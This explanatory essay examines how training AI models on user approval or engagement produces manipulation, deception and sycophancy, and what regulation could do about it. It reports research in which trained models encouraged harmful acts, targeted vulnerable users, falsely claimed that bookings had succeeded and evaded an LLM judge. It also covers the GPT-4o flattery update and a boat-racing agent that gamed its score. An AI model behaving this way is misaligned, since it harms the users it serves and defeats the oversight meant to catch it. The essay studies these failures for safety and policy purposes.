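# Regulating AI systems that manipulate or miscommunicate without being designed to

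## What manipulation, miscommunication and regulation mean here

An AI system can manipulate people, or leave them with false beliefs, even if nobody designed it to. Developers train such systems to increase a number, such as the share of answers that users approve or the minutes that users spend on a service. Flattering people, alarming them or repeating what they already think can increase that number. People disagree about whether and how governments should intervene, and part of the disagreement is about words. "Manipulation" and "deception" usually refer to things someone does on purpose, so both words need adjusting when the influence results from training.

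### How a language model acquires an objective

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of human writing. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software compares the guess with the actual word and makes small corrections to the model's internal numbers so that a better guess is more likely next time. Through this process, models also pick up facts and learn to simulate parts of human reasoning, as Tarsney (2024) explains in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. They pick up less welcome habits too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that novels and other training texts contain manipulation, which developers struggle to filter out because it can be subtle.

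A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes the usual steps. People write sample answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which scores new answers. Finally, the language model generates answers in bulk and the reward model scores them. This last step makes preferred answers more probable and the others less so, according to the textbook chapter *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

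Under the Bradley–Terry model, the common choice for such comparisons, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives about 88 per cent. The formula has no term for whether A is true, so truth affects the score only as far as the people who did the ranking could recognise it and cared about it.

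The score is the system's *objective*, the quantity that training pushes it to increase. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The score can rise while the system gets worse at achieving the designer's real goal.

### A subscription assistant

In an invented example, people pay a monthly fee to ask an AI assistant about their health and money, such as whether a rash needs a doctor, whether to pay off a loan early or where to keep their savings. They can rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. The *developer*, the company that trains the model (EU law calls it the provider), collects the ratings and trains each new version to earn more thumbs up. The *deployer*, here an insurance company, offers the assistant to its customers, collects the fee and adds its own instructions. The *user* asks the questions and rates the answers. One company can be both developer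 and deployer, but often one firm knows how the model was trained and another knows who is using it.

The assistant's objective is the share of its answers that earn a thumbs up, but the user and developer want good advice. For some questions, the rating tracks the quality of the advice quite well. A user who asks how to cancel a standing order finds out within minutes whether the instructions work. If she asks whether to move her savings, she rates the answer today but may not know for ten years whether the advice was good. The rating is the weakest proxy for good advice when she cannot judge the answer herself, which is also when she has most reason to ask.

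Economists and engineers call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people or training procedures aim at it. Carroll and colleagues apply the law to human feedback and describe feedback tampering, in which a system influences users so that their ratings rise while their welfare does not. The risk is known within the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers over-optimisation and Goodhart's law in its chapter on RLHF, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a chapter on over-optimisation that includes a part on managing proxy objectives.

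### Reliable pursuit of the wrong goal

A *robustly optimised* system scores well on its objective with many kinds of users and in many situations, whether or not the objective is the right one. Robustness is usually desirable in engineering, but it does not guarantee that a system does what its designers intended. The trade magazine Electronic Specifier describes a well-known experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score meant a fast race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. Although it crashed, caught fire and travelled the wrong way, it scored higher than it would have by finishing the course. More training would have made the agent circle more efficiently rather than finish the race.

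A system can also go wrong because it isn't robust. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which language models and game-playing agents reached perfect accuracy in training and then pursued different goals in unfamiliar surroundings. An assistant that gives sound advice to the people who tested it and odd advice to everyone else has this fault, and wider testing can expose it. Wider testing against the same score would not expose the boat's fault. If the subscription assistant earned 90 per cent approval among old and young in every country where insurers offer it, that would be good evidence that it optimises approval robustly, but hardly any evidence about the quality of its advice. *The HAL dilemma*, an essay from the think tank Brookings, similarly argues that a system trained on ratings can become highly skilled at manipulation without any conscious choice, because its training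 aimed at the wrong metric.

### Four axes

Whether a result counts as manipulation when no one chose to manipulate depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues reviewed definitions from philosophy and computer science and found that they vary along four axes: incentives, intent, harm and covertness. They treat these as possible ingredients of a definition and find problems with each.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. A causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what, makes this testable in principle. In the assistant's case, an arrow runs from the answer to the user's mood, and another from her mood to the button. Because a path from the assistant's action to its reward passes through her mood, training gives it an incentive to influence her mood. The incentive's strength depends on how much power the system has over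 people and on the time span of the reward. For example, an assistant trained on single ratings can raise its reward with a pleasing sentence, while one trained on renewals after twelve months could do so by making its users dependent. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because training may never find the behaviour that would raise the reward, and a model may manipulate simply by imitating its training texts.

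*Intent* is supposed to separate systematic behaviour from accident. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, whether or not it has mental states. One proposal they discuss, by their co-author Henry Ashton and inspired by criminal law, counts a result as intended if the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. To check whether the system foresaw the result, someone would have to know what the model predicts about the world, and language models do not store such predictions in readable form. But without an intent requirement, one stray sentence, produced by chance during training, could count as manipulation.

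On one account, an action *harms* a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This is hard to apply because people change their minds and habits anyway, often for the better. The right comparison is therefore with the person she would have become without the system, whom nobody can observe. But defining manipulation as any deliberate influence, harmful or not, would be too broad. It would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster, which is useful only because it influences them.

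*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. This is the least convincing of their suggestions. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most people recognise nagging and guilt trips at once and still call them manipulation. Klenk adds the example of the "roach motel", a subscription that takes one click to start but is slow and tiring to cancel, as its victims can plainly see. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation must be hidden, then exposing it ends it, which makes victims responsible for defending themselves. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the weaker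 claim that covertness is common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Judging an output by its effect

Tarsney requires neither intent nor covertness and focuses on how a statement affects the person who receives it. That person is compared with herself under *semi-ideal conditions*, in which she has been shown all relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the matter. She need not be an expert, reason well or draw the right conclusion.

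A statement is then *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the user's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. In both cases, she is judging what to endorse for herself as she actually is, with the time and knowledge she has. For beliefs, the distance can be a number. Suppose the user thinks it 40 per cent likely that a supplement helps her sleep, and would say 60 per cent after seeing the studies. An answer that moves her to 70 brings her closer. An answer that moves her to 90 is deceptive, even though it pushes her in the right direction, because she is now 30 points off instead of 20. For choices, Tarsney offers only a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to lead her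 to an option that she would, under semi-ideal conditions, consider worse than the one she would otherwise have taken.

Tarsney leaves mental states out for two reasons. Philosophers disagree on whether present AI systems have any, and a system that talks people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Tarsney uses the addressee's own considered judgement as the standard, rather than the objective truth, because of a worry about paternalism. For example, a system built to produce correct beliefs might hide a vaccine's side effects so that people rightly conclude that vaccines are safe.

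The definition is hard to apply directly. Researchers would have to measure what people believe before and after an answer, and then what they endorse after long study, for many people and many questions. Tarsney concedes that this would take thousands of working hours for a single model and is not realistic at scale. A regulator using the definition would not have to establish a machine's intentions, but the measurements it requires instead take too much work, for now, to be made routinely.

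Klenk takes a position in between, on which influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its form is not explained by a wish to show people good reasons. The typical case is a shop owner who uses software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells more. The winning version may contain a trick that the owner never intended and never checked for. Klenk calls this indifference, and the description fits a model trained on thumbs-up ratings very well. It perhaps fits too well, since Klenk admits a risk that every generative system would count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad.

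### A sales pitch, a compliment and a mistake

Suppose the insurer instructs the subscription assistant to mention the insurer's own savings fund. A user asks where to put her savings, and the assistant replies, truthfully, that the fund won an award last year. It omits that a cheaper fund won an award from a more credible body. (The example is adapted from Tarsney's, in which a car maker does the same with a safety prize.) The four axes give no clear verdict. The intention is the insurer's, and the assistant has an incentive of its own only if such recommendations raised its reward in training. The user can see whose fund it is but not what the assistant left out, and the harm depends on the fees. Under Tarsney's more direct test, the assistant deceived her, even though its statement was true, if she would not endorse the belief that this fund is the better one after seeing both awards and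 both price lists. It also manipulated her if she buys the fund and, with that information, would rank doing so below what she would otherwise have done. Applied to people, this standard would condemn much ordinary advertising. Tarsney accepts that and argues for stricter rules for AI than for humans, because software can tailor such pitches to millions of people at once.

Another user writes that he feels well and plans to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. The assistant praises him for listening to his body, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. The incentive is clear, and researchers call this habit *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Whether there is intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense depends on whether the praise is part of a systematic pattern that helps to win high ratings. He may notice the compliment without knowing that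 ratings produced it, and the harm could be grave. The praise fails Tarsney's test if it makes him surer of a plan that he would reject after reading the evidence. The tests can give different results for harmless flattery. "What a thoughtful question", in front of a correct answer that he follows, passes Tarsney's test because it changes neither his beliefs nor his choices for the worse. It might well fail Klenk's, since the assistant uses the phrase because it is effective.

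In the example of a mistake, a user asks for the last day to file a tax return, and the assistant gives a date that was right two years ago because it appeared in older texts in the training data. On the axes of incentive and intent, this is not manipulation, even if the user is fined, because nothing in training favoured the wrong date over the right one. By Tarsney's definition, the answer is deceptive because it moved her away from the correct date, which is public, and it is also manipulative if she files late. This is odd, because Tarsney elsewhere treats invented facts as a failure of capability and deception as a failure of alignment (the system's goals), a distinction the definition does not make. The distinction can also be hard to draw in practice. Carroll and colleagues mention the suggestion that models sound authoritative when they are wrong because the people who rated them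 preferred an authoritative tone. If so, training rewarded the confidence with which the assistant stated the wrong date.

### Neighbouring terms

Useful terms must account for both the effect on the user, which shows that something went wrong, and the training history, which shows what kind of failure it was. *Miscommunication*, the broadest term, is a mismatch between what an output leads the user to believe and what is true or was meant. The outdated tax date is one example. Another is a correct sentence about "the normal dose" that a user with kidney disease takes to mean normal for her, because she and the system lack common ground, the shared assumptions on which conversation relies.

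*Deception* is narrower and means causing a false belief in a way that serves the speaker's goal or, for a machine, its objective. The false reassurance about the tablets qualifies because it earned approval. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use a stricter definition that requires someone to cause the false belief deliberately. They also require manipulation to be deliberate, but they measure a model's tendency to manipulate by counting manipulative cues in its text, which measures conduct, not purpose.

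*Manipulation* is influence on beliefs or choices that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. It need not involve a falsehood. *Persuasion* also changes minds, but it can do so through "reasons that a person can consciously evaluate" (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a kind of persuasion and contrast it with *rational* persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. The line between manipulation and rational persuasion is not always clear. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets work on the emotions and add no information, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as not obviously manipulative. *Coercion* leaves a person's judgement intact but removes the acceptable alternatives.

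Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish *process harm*, the disrespect to a person's reasoning even when an attempt to manipulate them fails, from *outcome harm*, the loss they suffer when it succeeds against their interest. The distinction matters in law because, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes, much manipulation and deception is legal, including adultery, and some further harm must be proved before it becomes a legal wrong.

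### Three kinds of instrument

In *command-and-control regulation*, the state requires or forbids conduct and punishes breaches. The command might be a ban on manipulative techniques, or a standard that the subscription assistant must meet before an insurer may offer it. The control is a fine or an order to withdraw the assistant. Such a rule needs a definition that an inspector can apply.

A *transparency requirement* makes a company disclose facts without dictating how its system must behave. The insurer might have to tell users that their ratings train the assistant, or the developer might have to open its test results to an *audit*, a check by someone outside the company. Tarsney proposes a requirement of this kind, under which AI-generated text would carry a record of the model and prompt that produced it.

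*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. The man who stopped taking his tablets could sue, and a court would have to decide whether the developer who trained the system on thumbs-up ratings, the insurer who sold the subscription, or neither owes him compensation.

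## How training for approval or engagement produces manipulation

Training for approval selects among a model's answers, making higher-rated ones more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question vary. If a man tells a subscription assistant that he wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, one reply might open with a warning and another with a compliment. If people in his position press thumbs up slightly more often after the compliment, the next version of the assistant compliments users slightly more often, and the next round of training starts from that version.

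An answer can get a high rating because it is right or because it exploits a weakness in the person rating it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) names several such weaknesses. People like answers that confirm their opinions, they rate advice before its consequences arrive, and they cannot see everything the software does on their behalf. The paper calls a user "gameable" if an AI system can win that user's approval by harmful means.

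Developers still have reasons to train on users' ratings. The ratings are free, they track the satisfaction that keeps people subscribing, and they let a model adapt to each person. But users bring their histories and worries to the conversation, so training can also teach the model different tricks for different kinds of user. This danger is much smaller with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

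### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens. They used language models to simulate the users, because training a model to manipulate real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training and behaved almost faultlessly at the start. The same model simulated the users in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in the other.

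The researchers trained the model with repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and does not need ranked answers to the same question. In each round, the current version of the model held new conversations with the simulated user, which scored every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then updated the model on both. They stopped when the scores no longer rose. About 128,000 different opening situations kept the model from memorising what worked.

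In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a temptation such as gambling, drugs or theft, and gives high scores to replies that support giving in to it. The model learned to encourage such behavior and even give practical tips. In one transcript, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asks whether she may sell medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The model describes the plan as a temporary loan and advises her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

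In *booking-assistance*, a user wants to book a flight, a restaurant table or a hotel room, but the booking tool returns an error. Only the model can see the error, and admitting it lowers the score. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

The users in *action-advice* are undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes or neglecting their medication. If they go ahead, the simulation gives them a pleasant experience, which raises their later scores. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In *political-questions*, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

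These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger with more training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. Williams and colleagues expect other training methods to have the same effect, because they attribute the habits to the ratings rather than to KTO. An earlier version of their experiment, which trained only on the best conversations, produced similar behaviour more slowly and less reliably.

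Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. One simulated user was a restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, who feared losing his job through exhaustion. The model wrote that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and it planned to recommend a small dose. In almost all such reasoning, the model justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct reasons for what they already want to do. The written reasoning is weak evidence of intent because the researchers used an extreme instruction to elicit it, and other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

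### When one user in fifty is vulnerable

Users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of users. Most gave high scores to sound advice, while "gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each person. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the other profiles implied that the users made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to them and appropriate advice to everyone else.

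A calculation with invented figures for the subscription assistant shows why training would favour this. Suppose that 2 per cent of its users are vulnerable, and that honest answers get a thumbs up from 70 per cent of each group, vulnerable or not. Manipulative answers get a thumbs up from 95 per cent of the vulnerable users but only 20 per cent of the others, who recognise the manipulation.

| Strategy | Calculation | Overall approval |
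|---|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 20 | 21.5% |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.02 × 70 + 0.98 × 70 | 70.0% |
| Manipulate only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 70 | 70.5% |

Crude manipulation would be a commercial disaster, and training would quickly remove it. Targeted manipulation scores highest. It adds half a percentage point to the overall average on the developer's charts. The developer would need roughly 67,000 ratings of each version to distinguish that gain from chance with reasonable confidence, and it would then look like an improvement. But the training procedure compares answers in particular conversations rather than using the overall average, and in conversations with vulnerable users the manipulative answer leads by 25 points. With a million subscribers, the half point would represent 20,000 manipulated people.

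The calculation assumes that the assistant can tell who is vulnerable. If it is unsure, manipulation raises its expected score only when the chance that a given user is vulnerable exceeds two-thirds, because a wrong guess loses 50 points and a right one gains 25. To raise that chance from 2 per cent to two-thirds, a clue would have to be 98 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. If half the users were vulnerable, a clue that was twice as common would be enough.

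Williams and colleagues tried weaker clues, but only in the easier case in which half the users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model soon learned to manipulate users who liked red and treat those who liked blue properly. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out the difference from the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others, so people who would never have rewarded manipulation received it too. These tests do not establish that a faint clue is enough when only one user in fifty is vulnerable. In the 2 per cent experiment, the profile made the vulnerability almost explicit. Depending on the product, a commercial assistant that remembers past conversations might hold equally plain information.

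### Safety data and model judges

One remedy is to continue safety training alongside training on ratings. Williams and colleagues tried this by mixing in two public collections of examples that mark safe answers as good and harmful ones as bad. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only a little. But the model did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was, which makes such systems harder to audit.

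*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) complicates this result. The experiment also used gameable users, and it found that safety training can reduce or increase the harm a model learns, depending on the design of the environment. Users who wanted encouragement scored replies higher for asking questions and lower for hedging or deflecting. On political questions, agreement with the user's beliefs mattered most, while refusals and words of caution lowered the score. Such users therefore penalize much of what a safety-trained model does to protect people.

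Another remedy is to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They asked it a general question about harm in one, gave it written principles in another, and used a five-point scale with a strict cut-off in a third. In the fourth, they trained the model being trained against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. These versions often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best.

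With a judge in place, the model in the booking setting stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The judge let these conversations through, although it could see the tool's error message and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. It also missed subtle steering in action-advice. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. Adding a judge means that training favours whatever both pleases the user and escapes the judge. A good judge is still worth having, because lying about a booking is worse than discouraging one with remarks about the weather, but the remaining manipulation is likely to be the kind that is hardest to recognise.

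### The unethical optimisation principle

The experiments with simulated users show that training can find harmful strategies. Mathematicians had already studied how likely a search is to end with one in finance and insurance. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to set prices. The system could charge riskier customers more, or it could exploit customers' psychology and their reluctance to shop around. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) argue that a system that maximises profit is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy, even if such strategies are rare, unless its objective sufficiently accounts for that risk.

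"An unethical optimization principle" defines an unethical strategy in economic terms, as one that carries a risk of fines, compensation or boycotts if people find out. Apart from prediction errors, a strategy's true return is its apparent return minus the expected penalty. The system has access only to the apparent return. If ethical and unethical strategies are equally good after penalties, the unethical ones must have a higher average apparent return, by an amount Δ. Their apparent returns usually also have a wider spread, by a factor of 1 + γ.

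The *unethical odds ratio*, written Υ (upsilon), measures how much the search magnifies the problem. If η is the share of available strategies that are unethical and p is the probability that the system picks one, then

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

A ratio of 1 means that the system is no more likely than random choice to pick an unethical strategy. If 5 per cent of strategies are unethical and the ratio is 10, the system picks an unethical one about 35 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are unethical, the same ratio means it picks one about 9 per cent of the time.

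The size of Υ depends on how often extreme returns occur. When returns follow the bell curve, extremes are rare and the best strategies have similar returns, so a small advantage decides which comes first. Υ then grows without limit as the search widens, provided that unethical strategies have any advantage in average or spread, but it grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies. When returns have a fat tail, a few strategies do enormously better than the rest. Luck then matters more, and most of the lucky strategies are ethical because most strategies are. In this case Υ settles at (1 + γ)^ν, where a lower ν means a fatter tail. With ν = 7, a spread 5 per cent wider (γ = 0.05) gives a ratio of about 1.4, and one 50 per cent wider (γ = 0.5) gives about 17.

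The problem is worse because approval ratings have a maximum. The 2019 preprint of *An Unethical Optimization Principle* considers the case where returns are capped. If the cap is higher for unethical strategies, the probability of picking one approaches 1 as the search grows. In the invented example above, the assistant could reach 70 per cent approval with honesty and 70.5 per cent by targeting. A thorough enough search will find the strategies that gain the extra half point, however rare they are, so optimising the same objective more thoroughly makes the result less honest.

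The advice to regulators and owners follows from the same mathematics. Ideally, they should build the ethical cost into the objective. Where that is not feasible, they should draw a large sample of strategies, rank it by apparent return and have people examine the top of the list, which will contain a disproportionate number of the unethical ones. They can also use the results to estimate roughly how common such strategies are overall. If 30 of the top 100 turn out to be unethical and Υ is 10, the share in the whole sample is about 4 per cent. Beale and colleagues warn against treating such estimates as precise, but the ranking is still sound practical guidance because it directs scarce inspectors to the strategies the system is most likely to adopt.

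The paper describes its model as deliberately oversimplified. The model assumes that the system picks the best of many independently drawn strategies, whereas training changes a language model step by step, and neighbouring strategies tend to have similar returns. The definition of "unethical" also depends on expected penalties, so a manipulative practice that nobody ever punishes counts as ethical. The principle can explain why a system ignores fines that are missing from its objective, but regulators must first decide which practices deserve a fine.

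### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies and politicians compete for audiences, which adds to the pressure created by users rating individual answers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition in sales, elections and social media. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

Researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates, and posts about news articles. For each product, candidate, or article, each model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people with different biographies chose between them. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what each simulated person had thought of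 both versions. The models were instructed throughout to stay faithful to the source.

After training, the models competed against their untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Share of texts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
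| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

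The flagged share rose in nine out of ten combinations of model and harm. El and Zou stress the relative increases, the largest of which is 188.6 per cent, for Qwen's disinformation on social media, but the absolute rates are mostly low. Llama's 14 per cent rise in misleading sales pitches amounts to about three or four more per thousand. The abstract sets this rise beside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different runs. Llama made the sales gain under rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent.

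The checks were also crude. Any number missing from the source counted as disinformation. One flagged post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had "at least 78", which is an error but not really propaganda. Phrases such as "take back" were enough for a post to count as populist. A case from the sales task is more troubling. The untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model added "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a material that appears nowhere in the product description. No one had asked the model to make a false claim about the product, which is what consumer law prohibits.

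The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and city or country), the models again became more persuasive. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19 and 18 per cent, while average election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training to win an audience often makes a model less truthful, to a degree that depends on what the audience rewards. This is narrower than the paper's own summary, "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment".

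### What a simulated audience cannot prove

A simulation can show that a training process can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products, because that depends on how real people rate answers. Williams and colleagues claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings. They argue that the 2 per cent result makes realism less important, because a small minority rewarding harmful replies is enough. This is a fair reply to the objection that most people are sensible, but it does not address the experiment's other artificial features: the booking tool always failed, harmful choices led to pleasant experiences, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten exchanges, training became too unstable to show a significant increase in harm, so the experiment gives no evidence about a system that slowly makes someone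 dependent over months.

El and Zou also raise the possibility that a model simulating an audience favours texts in its own style, in which case training would exploit a quirk of the software instead of a human weakness. They tested this with people for one model and one task. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), participants said that the trained Llama's product description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained version's. That is close to the simulated result, but the statistics overstate the certainty because they treat every choice as independent, when the 925 choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of descriptions. The test confirmed that the trained texts were more persuasive, but it could not show whether the false claims were the reason. Real customers can also look things up, return goods and punish a seller who invents facts, which El and Zou concede might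 reduce the problem.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their experimental results but does not show that the training caused these cases, because those platforms also attract people looking for companionship and support.

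### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real-world case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, none of which OpenAI intended.

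OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company had changed the training. Its reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model handled memory and how recent its information was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

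Before launch, automated evaluations looked fine, and so did an A/B test in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers gave more weight to the positive test results, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

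OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In his blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

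The episode is limited evidence because outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI published no measurements, described its findings as an early assessment and had changed several things at once. But unlike the simulations, the episode involved real users, a commercial product and a developer that had good reason to avoid the result. The A/B test measured whether users liked the new version, and they did, so it could not reveal that their approval was the problem. The arithmetic for the subscription assistant would predict this kind of failure.

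Flattery that targets only a few users should worry regulators because it is harder to notice. GPT-4o's flattery was general, and so many people noticed it that OpenAI reversed the update within days. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, most journalists, testers and customers would have seen a normal chatbot, and the flattered users would have had little reason to complain.

### Weaker use of ratings

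OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy, deception and similar faults as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test specifically for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and in some cases run a trial phase with volunteers. These measures improve how a finished model is inspected, but they do not include dropping user ratings from training.

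Another developer has restricted its use of programs that predict whether a user will press thumbs up or continue the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on conversational models in commercial use, found that these predictions agreed well with the developer's ordinary measure of quality but were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no rating when the model asked a clarifying question and then rewarded the final answer, so the program predicting thumbs up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the program favoured flattery. Some activities, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of ratings from others, such as making images, so it could predict approval by recognising the activity without judging the answer.

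After a failed experiment, the developer stopped training directly on these predictions. It now uses them as additional scores when it ranks sample answers and selects the best ones for further training. This should weaken the pressure, because a flattering answer must also do well on other measures, but it does not remove it. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning also selected preferred answers and trained on them, and it increased misrepresentation when the audience's preference was the only criterion. How much protection the change offers therefore depends on whether the other scores are low for answers that please the recipient but are bad for them.

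## How a well-trained system miscommunicates

Suppose the developer of the subscription assistant stops using thumbs-up ratings and trains it only on whether its answers are correct. Training then no longer rewards the assistant for flattering users or working out which of them are vulnerable. The assistant can still leave people with false beliefs, partly because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing.

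### Why guessing pays

AI researchers use the word *hallucination* for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could work out someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate of a model fresh from this stage should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once,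 the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. The result holds even when the training text contains no errors.

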